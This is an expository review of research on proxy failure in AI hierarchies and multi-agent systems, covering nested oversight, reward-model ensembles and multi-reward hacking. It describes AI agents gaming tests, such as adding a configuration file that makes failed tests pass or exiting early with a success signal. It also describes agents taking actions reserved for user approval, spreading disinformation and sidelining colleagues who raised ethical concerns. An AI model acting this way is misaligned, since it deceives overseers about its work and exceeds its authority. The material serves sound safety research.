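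*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation for chains of AI agents. It assumes, for illustration, that each handoff loses 3% of the user's intent, so a chain of five agents loses about 14% and a chain of ten loses about 26%.

Independence matters more here than the figure of 0.9. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and 0.9 corresponds to about 26°. Independent errors turn the proxy in unrelated directions, which is why five of them still leave a correlation of 0.59. If all five turned it the same way, the last proxy would be 129° from G and the correlation would be −0.63, so raising that proxy would tend to lower G. This could happen if each level cared slightly more about speed, and slightly less about reliability, than the level above. If the errors canceled, the fifth proxy could match G perfectly. Agents built from the same model probably share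 some biases, so assuming independence may be too optimistic for them.

The chain model also assumes that nobody looks past the level directly below. Suppose the company tries the finished software on a few customers, and this rough measure correlates with G at only 0.7. For each measure, the ratio of signal to noise is r²/(1 − r²), and these ratios add when the errors are independent. The fifth proxy contributes 0.54 and the trial 0.96, so the best combination of the two correlates with G at 0.77. The trial supplies most of the combined ratio, even though every link in the chain is more accurate than the trial.

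*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) makes a related argument that messages between agents can't hold more information about a task than the original context did. But that limit applies to an agent that uses its context perfectly. A real model may overlook things in a long document, and another agent's short summary can then help it even though the summary contains less information.

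### Layers of middle management

*Recursive Middle Manager Hell*, a forum post, argues that the layers of a company do more damage than they would if their errors simply added up. A chief executive can see whether the company makes money, and a worker can see whether the widgets come out right. But once there are three layers of middle management, people in the central layer never talk to anyone who deals directly with a real problem, so they can judge each other only by rough proxies. Managers who care most about promotion tend to get it, and they promote people like themselves. Employees start by doing what looks valuable, later pretend to do it, and eventually stop thinking of it as pretence. In the chain model, this means that the errors are in the same direction and grow over time.

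The post's evidence is five anecdotes. The post says that one of them may have nothing to do with middle management. Another, about two technical teams at Spotify that each kept building an overlapping tool, seems to be more about rivalry than the depth of the hierarchy. The post calls its arguments "pretty abstract and handwavy" and suggests empirical research on how common the problem is and how large its effect is.

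Only part of the argument carries over to AI. AI agents don't have careers in the ordinary sense, and a supervisor can in principle read every message they exchange and replace them all in an afternoon, whereas the managers in the anecdotes took months to act on a problem. But even without ambitious agents, the hierarchy could drift toward selecting for appearances if the company keeps whichever coordinator reports the best results and the coordinator keeps whichever agents make its reports look good. The experiments on AI hierarchies described below are too short to show whether this happens.

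### When failure below hurts the level above

A level that suffers from failures below it has a reason to correct them. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, call the result a proxy cascade. In their example, a firm's managers want profit and reward the sales department for revenue, and the department rewards its salespeople for the number of calls they make.

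The salespeople may start to cut calls short, which raises the number of calls but loses sales. Revenue then falls, so the department has a reason to change its targets. If the department instead inflates its revenue with an accounting trick, profits suffer and the managers have a reason to step in. If nobody does, the firm may go bankrupt and lose its customers to a better-run competitor. Pressure from higher levels therefore limits how far the lower-level proxies can drift.

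The five-proxy model has no feedback up the chain, so it leaves out this correction. If correction raised the four lower links from 0.9 to 0.99 and left the top link at 0.9, the fifth proxy's correlation with G would rise from 0.59 to 0.86. If the links' errors are independent, even perfect correction of the lower links could not raise that correlation above the top link's 0.9.

The top measure is therefore the weak point, since it is usually a proxy too. John and colleagues list profit as a proxy for prosperity and well-being. They also describe fast-food companies that exploit addictive eating. Taste and reward signals normally track nutrition, and the companies profit when those signals fail to. The cascade does nothing to stop this, because the failure doesn't reduce profit. The same could happen at the software company. If the coordinator notices that modules pass their own checks and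 then break the build, it will tighten M₂, and M₁ will improve. But if the 400 tests don't cover busy days, the hierarchy will only be pursuing the same incomplete measure with more discipline. That may even do harm, since the slack between levels had been limiting the optimisation pressure on M₁.

Correction can also come too late. If the coordinator retrains its agents every week and customers' losses take a year to appear, the agents go through 52 rounds of training before the first correction. Bankruptcy is even slower, and it disciplines firms only by removing some of them while others carry on. John and colleagues give a biological example in which this kind of removal seems to offer little protection. In some bird species, females' preferences have produced ornaments so extravagant that they may raise the risk of extinction. A country with one AI system running its electricity grid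 would also have little protection, because it would have no second grid to take over.

Even a supervisor who knows that a measure has failed may be unable to abandon it. Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation, but no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually dropped the policy. When supervisors respond to a failed measure, the agents often find another way to raise the score, and the supervisors add further requirements. John and colleagues call this cycle the proxy treadmill and expect it to make measures and bureaucracies steadily more complicated.

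The sales department is hypothetical, and John and colleagues say the biological version needs much more research. They make a good case that higher levels have an incentive to correct lower ones, but their examples can't show how often that incentive outweighs the accumulation of error.

### Recursive reward modelling

Developers could also build a hierarchy from the bottom up, using each system they have trained to help supervise a stronger one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) proposed one such method, recursive reward modelling. A person first trains an agent, A₁, on tasks simple enough to judge without help. A₁ then helps the person evaluate the work of a more capable agent, A₂. A reward model learns from these assisted judgements and is used to train A₂. A₂ then helps evaluate A₃, and so on. At the software company, A₁ might learn to find bugs in single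 functions, and an engineer might use its bug reports to judge whole modules that A₂ wrote.

The proposal assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Unlike the five-proxy chain, it has a person take part in every step, who can compare each new agent's work with the true goal. That safeguard weakens as the work gets harder to follow. If A₁ never looks at configuration files, an engineer who relies on it may reward an A₂ that takes shortcuts there. A₂ is then poorly suited to help find the same shortcuts in A₃. This is the informed oversight problem repeated at each level, and an early blind spot can pass to every later agent.

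Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) points out that recursive reward modelling could produce ideas that no human would have and teach long-term strategies that rewarding each step for immediate approval would not. Both would make the resulting system more competitive but could also make it more dangerous.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) puts the whole hierarchy inside one model, which splits a task into parts, solves them and writes the rubrics that score the solutions. A model that marks its own work could easily learn to mark generously, so training favours rubrics whose rankings agree with verified outcomes. This checks the evaluator directly against results rather than through the chain of supervision, but it only works for tasks whose outcomes someone can verify.

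### Nested oversight

In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often this process would succeed. They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a model trying to defeat oversight, and give every model a separate rating for each role.

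The ratings use the Elo system, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the other model's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer that is 400 points behind wins 1 game in 11, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues then relate these ratings to a model's general ability, which they measure by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They assume that once a model has the minimum general ability needed to play a game, its rating in each role rises linearly with general ability until extra ability stops helping. The slope can differ between the roles, so general ability may help the overseer more than its opponent, or less.

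The whole process succeeds only if every step does. With n steps, the probability is

$$P(n) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

More layers of supervision leave a smaller gap for each overseer to bridge, but also create more chances to fail. Suppose the final model is 400 points of general ability above the first trusted overseer, and each of those points adds one point to a model's rating, both as an overseer and as the model being overseen.

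| Steps | First game: success per step | First game: overall | Second game: success per step | Second game: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% | 36% | 2% |

In the first game, the overseer has an even chance against a model 400 points more capable, so it must have a 400-point advantage against a model of equal ability. Splitting the gap into two equal steps leaves a 200-point advantage at each step. In the second game, the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, so it is more likely to lose than win at every step, however small, and each extra step makes overall success less likely.

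When overseers have a very large advantage at equal ability, the best number of steps approaches

$$n^{*} = \frac{\ln 10}{400} \times \text{general gap}$$

This is about 2.3 for a gap of 400 points and 11.5 for a gap of 2,000. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when the two slopes are equal and the overseer has no advantage at equal ability. Nesting therefore makes good use of an advantage that overseers already have, but it can't create one.

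They estimated the slopes by having language models play four games. Two were Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden opponent, and a debate in front of a judge. In the other two, a monitor looked for hidden faults in computer programs or tried to contain an AI in a simulated company. For a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the programs and 9.4% for the simulated company, and they were lower for larger gaps.

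The figure for debate is hardly better than chance, although it looks much better than the rest, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the programming game, general ability helped the overseen model much more than its overseer, mainly because more capable models more often produced a program that worked as the game required. Among the programs that worked, those from more capable models were no harder to detect.

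These figures are forecasts from a formula that assumes the steps are independent, since the experiments tested only single steps. In the first game above, two steps that each succeed 76% of the time could both succeed anywhere from 52% to 76% of the time, depending on how often they fail in the same cases. The models were following instructions to play an opponent, and every overseen model tried to win. If most real models don't resist oversight, the process would fail less often than forecast. Still, a small failure rate matters if developers repeat the process. If any failure meant permanent loss of control, a process that succeeds 99% of the time would have about an even chance of losing control within 69 rounds.

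Newer evidence on chains of cooperative models is more encouraging. In *Trust Functions* (2026), small models label training data for larger ones, which then label data for models larger still, from 0.6 billion parameters up to 14 billion. On strategy games, the largest model scored 39.1 when each student learned from all of its teacher's labels, and 48.2 when a filter kept only the labels that seemed trustworthy. It also scored higher with the filtered chain than when trained on correct answers. Unintentional errors therefore need not build up if someone can tell which labels to discard. However, none of the models was trying to get bad labels past the filter, so the experiment does not test the harder case that Engels and colleagues modelled.

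### When the sub-task replaces the goal

AI systems that divide work among agents are now common enough to test some of these arguments directly. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, an AI consultancy had to write a business plan for a situation where real companies had faced federal enforcement action. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender and a system for deciding which patients to treat for sepsis.

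With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals but worse on a score for ethical behaviour. Managers split each task into narrow pieces, and restrictions they didn't write into a sub-task tended to disappear. For the news recommender, single agents mostly added safeguards against misinformation, while teams almost never did. Reviewers helped little, because they often just ran the existing tests and approved the work. In the consultancy, some agents stopped emailing colleagues who had raised ethical concerns.

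The newer Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethics gap in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, but not in news recommendation. GPT models showed no general gap. Organisational structure made little difference in a sample of 90 consultancies that included flat and hierarchical ones, so dividing the work may have done more damage than adding levels.

In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did find a large difference between hierarchies and flat teams. Each of their 600 office tasks asked for some work and reserved certain actions for the user's approval. For example, an agent might have to prepare a batch of payments without sending any. The agents had the tools to do both the work and the reserved actions, and nobody was trying to trick them.

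| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks with all required work completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | about 85% |
| Network of peers | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| Hierarchies, all depths | 11.7% | 97.1% |

Unauthorised actions rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. If each level had independently added 2.7%, three levels would have produced only about 8%. Most of the lost restrictions were dropped at the first handoff, whatever the depth, rather than gradually as in the chain model. Deeper hierarchies had more agents that could act on an instruction after it had lost its restrictions. The numbers of agents, handoffs and tool calls all grew with depth, so Xu and colleagues don't attribute the rise to depth alone. But adding agents can't be the whole explanation, because networks of eight peers stayed below 1%.

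The two studies are consistent if the outcome depends on whether the agent that acts has seen the original request. Peers in the office tasks could act on the user's own words, while many agents in the consultancies had only a narrow role, even where the organisation was flat.

A capable agent at the bottom can also hide the weakening of a restriction. When GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role, the restriction weakened or vanished in 44.7% of team runs, but its hierarchies took unauthorised actions in only 1.0% of tasks. When Sol led and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did the work, the rate of unauthorised actions was 24.9%. Testing Sol alone would not have revealed this risk, and many companies will want this combination because it saves money.

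Xu and colleagues also compared two remedies. In the first, a separate component checked every action against the user's request. This reduced unauthorised actions for every combination of models and lowered the completion rate by only 1.6 percentage points overall. In the second, each agent passed a list of permissions to the next, which could narrow the list but never widen it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a rule of this kind. The second remedy stopped the unauthorised actions, but managers who couldn't foresee what their workers would need removed too many permissions, and completion fell by as much as 36.3 percentage points. The first remedy worked better because the component read the user's request directly, so a bad handoff between agents could not corrupt the check.

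### Can another supervisor repair the drift?

A supervisor can cause goal drift as well as correct it. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines goal drift as a temporary sub-goal coming to dominate the overall goal. One of its examples is a verifier that keeps rejecting correct answers because its own job is to block anything doubtful.

One study added a supervising agent to a team of five that answered questions by searching for information. An untrained supervisor that intervened at every handoff lowered the team's average score by 7.1 points, from 42.5, and more than doubled the number of turns. Limiting it to about a quarter of turns reduced the loss to 1.0 point. After the supervisor was trained on the true result, meaning whether its interventions improved the final answers, it raised the score by 5.3 points while still intervening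 at every handoff.

Other experiments find that layers can help. In *Multi²* (2026), a trained hierarchy beat a flat single model on simulated science tasks, and it held up much better on the hard ones than agents guided only by prompts. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) compared chains of two and three agents that refined each other's answers. The three-agent chain invented less and drifted 50.9% less from the intended meaning, but its answers were less accurate. Later agents seem to have removed some true details along with the invented ones, so a supervisor who measured only inventions would have overestimated the benefit of the third agent.

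Most of these systems pass instructions down the hierarchy. *ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026) comes closer to hierarchical reward specification because its manager agent defines the score. The manager asks a simulated client what matters and turns the answers into a weighted list of criteria. A worker agent uses the list to produce several attempts, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The researchers could measure the true result using criteria written by experts.

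| Criteria that guided the worker | True result, one attempt | True result, best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Written by the trained manager | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Written by experts | 0.70 | 0.81 |

With eight attempts, the manager's proxy achieved about 70% of the improvement that the experts' criteria did and showed no sign of overoptimisation. However, eight attempts put little pressure on a proxy, and the manager was rewarded in training according to the true result, which a real manager might never see. Masters and colleagues also warn that the manager could learn criteria that only correlate with good work. Their experiment used one manager and one worker. Neither it nor the other experiments trained several levels in turn, each only on the score set by the level above, so the compounding that the chain model predicts has not been tested directly.

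## Do distributed alternatives hold up better?

The software company could also distribute control instead of passing it down a chain. It could have several evaluators score each build, answer to several principals, or let several agents check and compete with one another. The usual argument for all of these designs is that different errors tend to cancel. Because this argument concerns measurement errors, it fits evaluators well but has little to do with principals, and it applies to competing agents only if they fail in different ways.

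### Evaluators who share their mistakes

Suppose N reviewers score every build and the company uses the average. Each reviewer's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ. The error of the average then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

With ten reviewers, 10% of the original variance remains if the errors are independent, and 55% remains if their correlation is 0.5. Adding more reviewers can't bring the variance below ρσ², because that part comes from errors they all share.

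The table applies this to the earlier example. True values and a single reviewer's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and the company keeps the highest-rated of 1,000 builds. If it could select directly on true value, it would get 3.2.

| Reviewers | Winner's true value, independent errors | Winner's true value, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
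| 100 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

When reviewers' errors are correlated, ten reviewers overrate the winning build by about 1.4 points on average, and about 1.3 of those points come from an error they all make. They will mostly agree about that build, so a company that relies on disagreement to detect overrating will get little warning.

Extra reviewers may also be worse than the one they replace. If the company divides a fixed set of training examples equally among ten reward models, and a model's error variance is inversely proportional to its number of examples, each model has ten times the variance of a single model trained on the full set. The average of the ten is then no better than that single model. A reviewer with a different kind of evidence, such as crash reports, helps more than another copy of the first.

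Instead of averaging, the company could go by the lowest score. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 10% chance of missing a particular flaw. All five miss it once in 100,000 cases if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if the same thing fools them all. The rule also rejects more good builds than a single reviewer would. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of good builds, the rule rejects 41%.

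Thomas Coste and colleagues tested such cautious rules on language models in 2023, using the method of Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model stands in for the human. They trained several reward models separately and scored each answer by the lowest of their scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, these rules practically eliminated overoptimisation and improved the true result by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, they reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated the rest.

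Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion later that year. They found that reward models which performed about equally well on ordinary answers could give very different scores once optimisation had moved the answers away from the training data. Ensembles can use that disagreement, and they did outperform single reward models. They worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training. But some hacks succeeded against every ensemble, because all the members made similar mistakes.

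### When the scores measure different things

Developers often combine scores for different qualities, such as correctness and brevity, and this can fail even if every score is accurate. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using a model that can either work carefully or guess. Suppose a careful answer is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time. If each quality earns one point, a careful answer earns 1.01 points on average. A guess is always short and is correct 10% of the time, so it earns 1.10. But if correctness actually matters nine times as much as brevity, a careful answer is worth 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a guess is worth 0.19.

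Li and colleagues prove that training on the sum then converges on guessing, even if the model mostly works carefully at first. The proof covers an idealised version of GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The result holds for any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for achieving either one, provided the easier reward can be achieved more reliably. In one of their calculations, the true reward first rises, because the model stops giving worthless answers, and then falls as the model shifts to guessing.

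They tested this by training Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. Before training, the model solved 7.6%.

| How training combined the rewards | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness plus brevity, equally weighted | 22.0% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
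| The lower of the two rewards | 21.9% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

Nine tokens is enough to state an answer but not to work one out. Taking the lower of the two rewards fails because it gives no reward to a correct answer that is too long and full reward to a short, lucky guess.

Reducing the weight on brevity can fail because GRPO takes each reward's difference from the group average and divides it by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a problem is so hard that all eight attempts are wrong, and four of them are short. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the rewards are 0.1 and 0, and their average and standard deviation are both 0.05. The short answers therefore score +1 and the long ones −1, exactly as they would with a weight of 1, so the small weight offers no protection on problems this hard. It still works in some cases. In another test, which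 rewarded negative numbers as answers, the 90–10 weighting left Qwen3-4B almost unharmed, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B solved only 4% of problems.

The method in the last row gives no reward for a wrong answer, half the reward for a correct one, and the full reward for one that is both correct and short. To decide which reward should come first, Li and colleagues train briefly on each one alone and choose the one that changes the model least. They reason that a reward with an easy shortcut quickly changes the model's behaviour in strange ways. This test picked correctness in every setting they tried, though they acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee a good reward.

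This result counts against the idea that adding more scores avoids the need for a controlling one, since the repair works by giving one reward control over the others. OpenAI described a similar problem with GPT-4o, where a reward based on users' ratings weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. But Li and colleagues used artificial secondary rewards and had a reliable check of correctness, so their experiments don't test what happens when several imperfect judges all measure the same quality.

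### What more principals can and can't fix

A company with one measure of success may neglect everyone whose interests the measure leaves out. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, traces misalignment to objectives that miss what people want, information people lack about the system, and conflict over whose interests count. Giving more people authority mainly addresses the conflict.

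One of LaCroix's examples is software that predicts crime for the police. Nobody can observe future crime, so the software learns from past arrests, which partly reflect where the police have patrolled. Based on its predictions, the police send more officers to the same neighbourhoods and make more arrests there. If the residents had a say, they could challenge the objective or stop the system. But arrest records would still not be a good measure of crime, and residents couldn't inspect the software unless someone gave them access.

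Having more principals can still help with one failure of proxies, which is that they omit features someone cares about. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, optimising a proxy pushes every omitted feature to its minimum. A principal who cares about an omitted feature has a reason to get it included. A data-protection regulator, for example, would want the proxy to include the security of customers' records. But someone must then find a way to measure security, and that measure can fail like any other.

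LaCroix also considers the view that alignment requires people to agree only on a fair procedure for setting objectives, not on the objectives themselves. A fair procedure can make a decision legitimate even if some people dislike it, but it doesn't fix flawed measures or reveal hidden information. Involving more people can also make the objective harder to specify. LaCroix suggests that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, succeeded partly because its target was narrow and few people had a direct stake in it.

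Combining preferences is also difficult. Suppose customers rank a company's three possible releases A, B, C, the regulator ranks them B, C, A, and the owners rank them C, A, B. Two of the three parties prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whoever decides the order of pairwise votes can therefore get any release they like, so a coordinating AI that draws up the agenda effectively chooses the release.

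Hoang (2020), in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, cites two theorems that show how general such problems are. Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions unless it makes one person a dictator. The conditions include respecting unanimous preferences and ranking two options without regard to the others. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any voting rule that picks a single winner, when at least three options could win, either lets one voter decide everything or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting a preference. The principals may therefore game the procedure themselves, before any AI system does.

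Hoang advises against asking too much of the procedure. One option is to give each outcome the median of people's scores. If five people score a release 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, both the average and the median are 6. If the last person claims 100 instead, the average rises to 24.4 but the median stays at 6. The same rule would stop one corrupted evaluator from dominating four sound ones. But the median would also stay at 6 if the two least satisfied people lowered their scores to zero, so it can hide serious harm to a minority.

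### Replacing the supervisor with an institution

Some proposals aim to reduce the need for a supervisor's corrections. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, compares training on human feedback to a city without property rights, where every transaction needs a policeman. Chai would instead divide an AI system into modules for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation. The modules would compete for computing resources, and those that performed well would receive more. People would design the modules and the rules of competition, and monitor the result. The aim is to make good behaviour each module's easiest strategy.

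Something still has to measure performance. If a module gets resources for appearing useful to the others, then appearing useful becomes a proxy for being useful. Chai considers the objection that a module might find it easier to cheat, as a factory may find it cheaper to pollute. Chai's answer is to count norms and structural constraints as part of the market, so that the rules module penalizes reckless exploration. But polluting is cheaper for a factory because nobody charges it for the damage, and defining the market to include such a charge doesn't create one. Chai aims only to penalize misalignment and make it detectable and correctable. The proposal is conceptual and doesn't show that competing modules would achieve this.

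King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole AI systems. The researchers argue that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible, and that people should manage misalignment through a diverse ecosystem of systems that balance and correct one another. Even if perfect alignment is impossible, several imperfect systems won't necessarily restrain one another, because they could fail together. Zenil, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that their experiments were a proof of principle using a simplified model of a much larger problem, and that he wasn't arguing for letting systems behave however they want.

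### The case for a varied population of agents

*Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a varied and changing population of proxies limits the damage when any one fails. It describes the brain as a collection of circuits for eating, drinking, mating and other goals, each a rough proxy for evolutionary fitness. The goals serve fitness better when they balance one another than when one takes over, as in addiction.

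Kurth-Nelson and colleagues give the example of a population of artificial agents that evolves by playing rock-paper-scissors. If every agent plays rock, a mutant that plays paper will take over, and then one that plays scissors. The population can cycle through these strategies indefinitely without improving. Beating current opponents is a poor proxy for playing well. In a varied population, an agent has to cope with many kinds of opponent at once, and Kurth-Nelson and colleagues cite research on more complex games in which this forces agents to find new strategies.

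Agents also need to work separately some of the time. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that groups of people do better when members first work alone and then combine their solutions, and that too much communication makes groups less diverse and less successful. They warn against concentrating artificial intelligence in one place and recommend systems with different objectives. Their short commentary relies on examples and contains no new data. Still, the examples suggest why variety might work, because an exploit that beats one agent may fail against another. Agents that all learn from one another's successes may lose that protection.

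### Competition makes a target of its own

A market rewards some things and not others, even though no supervisor writes down a score. Braganza argues that any measure that decides who wins a competition becomes a target for the competitors, and that this can happen even if none of them tries to game it. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath modelled such a process in science. In their model, laboratories that cut corners publish more papers, so they train more of the next generation, who inherit their methods. Rigour declines even though no scientist deliberately lowers their standards.

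Braganza adds conscience to the model, so that each agent cares to some extent about the shared goal as well as about winning. Agents choose how much effort to make, and losers sometimes drop out and imitators of the winners replace them. The angle γ between the proxy and the goal determines how pursuing only the proxy affects the goal. At 60°, each unit of progress on the proxy brings half a unit (cos 60°) of progress towards the goal, while at 120° it sets the goal back by half a unit.

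In this model, conscience can hold back the drift towards pure score-chasing that selection would otherwise produce. But competitive pressure can still undermine the agents' ability to pursue a goal they all share, which Braganza calls lock-in. This would explain why scientists still use the journal impact factor, which is based on how often other papers cite a journal's articles, despite widespread dissatisfaction with it. Braganza points out that although economists often assume market competition will eliminate firms with bad internal measures, nothing comparable eliminates an entire market or scientific system whose measure of success is bad.

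*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) offers some evidence from AI models. The researchers trained language models to win over simulated audiences in three competitive settings and measured how the models' messages changed.

| Setting | Gain in competitive success | Increase in misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% | 22.3% more disinformation |
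| Social media | 7.5% | 188.6% more disinformation |

This happened even when the instructions told the models to be truthful. The percentages are relative increases, so they don't show how common the misconduct was. Rivalry may not have been essential, since the prosecutor in Wei and colleagues' courtroom game also learned to invent evidence without a competitor. In both cases, training rewarded models for winning the approval of an audience that couldn't check the facts. Competition may do harm mainly by making that reward hard to give up, because honest sellers lose customers to dishonest ones.

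Agents can also fail together without competing. Suppose ten coding agents share a server with 100 gigabytes of memory. Each speeds up its own module by keeping 12 gigabytes of data in memory, and each module passes its tests on an otherwise idle server. Together they need 120 gigabytes, and everything slows down drastically. In Manheim's model, each agent's action helps until the sum of all the agents' actions passes a threshold, after which it does harm. No agent can see how close the sum is to that threshold. Overfishing has the same structure when each fleet sees only its own region. Limiting how hard each agent optimises can help prevent such accidents, but Manheim warns that it won't protect an agent from exploitation by others.

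### How a hack spreads from one coding agent to another

The most direct evidence about groups of AI agents comes from Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They exposed small open models to documents about how a flawed test system worked, then trained them on programming problems that used it. One model learned to add a configuration file that makes failed tests appear to pass, and another learned to end the test program early with a signal that means success. Hu and colleagues then showed these models' work to other models without this training. The researchers identified the hacks using a stricter test that the tricks could not fool.

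The table gives results for the configuration-file trick, after each model had seen ten of the hacking agent's programs from other tasks. The last column counts only tasks where the model's first attempt failed, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

| Model | First attempts that used a hack | Failed tasks on which a later attempt used one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |
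| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |

Some capable models copied the trick readily and others hardly at all, so capability alone doesn't explain the differences. GPT-5.5 rarely copied it until it had failed a task and had a chance to revise its work. The tricks also spread through written plans. Llama 3.3 70B hacked on up to 41% of problems when the model that used the configuration file wrote the plans, and on none when an ordinary model wrote them.

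Hu and colleagues also passed programs along chains of agents in which only the first had been trained to hack. A simple formula gives the condition for the hack to spread. Suppose a small fraction x of the programs in circulation are hacks, and each agent sees k of them. It has a chance of about kx of seeing a hack, and if it sees one, it copies the trick with probability θ. It solves the task without hacking with probability u. The fraction of hacks among the passing programs that it hands on is then about kθx/u, so hacks become more common if

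$$R = \frac{k\,\theta}{u} > 1$$

With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, R is 0.625 if the agent can solve 80% of tasks honestly, so the hack dies out, but R rises to 1.25 and the hack spreads if the agent can solve only 40%. Because honest solutions dilute the hacks, the risk of spread is greatest on tasks that are hard for everyone.

This matched what happened in one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks. Hacking increased from agent to agent, and comments in the programs justified it more often and more persuasively. When Qwen3-235B was given five examples of the sixth agent's programs, it hacked on 83% of the tasks it had initially failed, compared with 16% when given the original programs.

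### What coordinators and reviewers did

In another experiment, a coordinating model chose among four coders, one of which had been trained to hack. The coordinator was supposed to get tasks solved correctly at low cost, and it could see each coder's past programs and record on the flawed tests. The coordinators didn't hack anything themselves, but several chose the hacker more often than they chose the same coder without the hacking training. In a real team, giving the hacker more work would also put more of its code in front of the other agents.

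Hu and colleagues also had all four coders attempt the same task and another model combine their programs into a final version. Hacks almost never survived if an honest program had also passed the tests, but they often did if only the hacker's program had passed, particularly when Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro combined the programs. Having several coders therefore protected the team mainly on tasks that an honest coder could solve.

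Adding a separate model to accept or reject each program blocked most of the hacks, although even the best of these reviewers rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more hacks when they could see that a program had passed the flawed tests. This is another case of correlated error, because a reviewer who relies on the test results is no longer an independent check on them.

Hu and colleagues deliberately produced agents that hacked, so the experiments don't show how often hacking would start in an ordinary team. Agents that had only the documents or only the reinforcement learning passed on almost no hacking. But the results suggest that different models won't necessarily fail in different ways. These models came from several developers, and some of them acquired the same fault by reading one another's code.

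### Comparing distributed arrangements with a hierarchy

No experiment seems to have optimised a hierarchy and a distributed arrangement equally hard against flawed scores and then compared the true results. The closest comparison of structures is in Xu and colleagues' office tasks, where networks of peers took far fewer unauthorised actions than hierarchies did, but nobody trained those agents against a score. Hu and colleagues trained agents against a flawed score but didn't compare hierarchies with networks of peers.

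A commentary by Milind Watve, published with the article by John and colleagues, makes a rare direct comparison between hierarchical and distributed systems, and favours hierarchy. Watve argues that the head of a business can monitor profit and correct the measures used lower down, as in a proxy cascade. In science, no level has an objective view of the goal. Journals want citations, researchers want to publish in highly cited journals, and funders save time by counting publications instead of reading them, so each group reinforces the others' reliance on the same measure. But this comparison treats profit as the goal, and for society profit is only another proxy.

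Without a direct test, the comparison depends on how each arrangement handles particular problems, such as the number of targets an agent can exploit. Every level of a hierarchy adds a score that the agent could exploit. In a distributed arrangement, the number of evaluators the agent has to fool matters more. Suppose each of ten evaluators has an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw that the agent can exploit. If the agent needs approval from only one of them, as when a company lets its agents choose their own reviewer, it has a 40% chance of finding an opening, and adding reviewers raises that chance. If it needs approval from all ten, the chance is about one in 10 trillion. If the ten are copies of one model, they share the same flaws, so the chance is 5% in either case.

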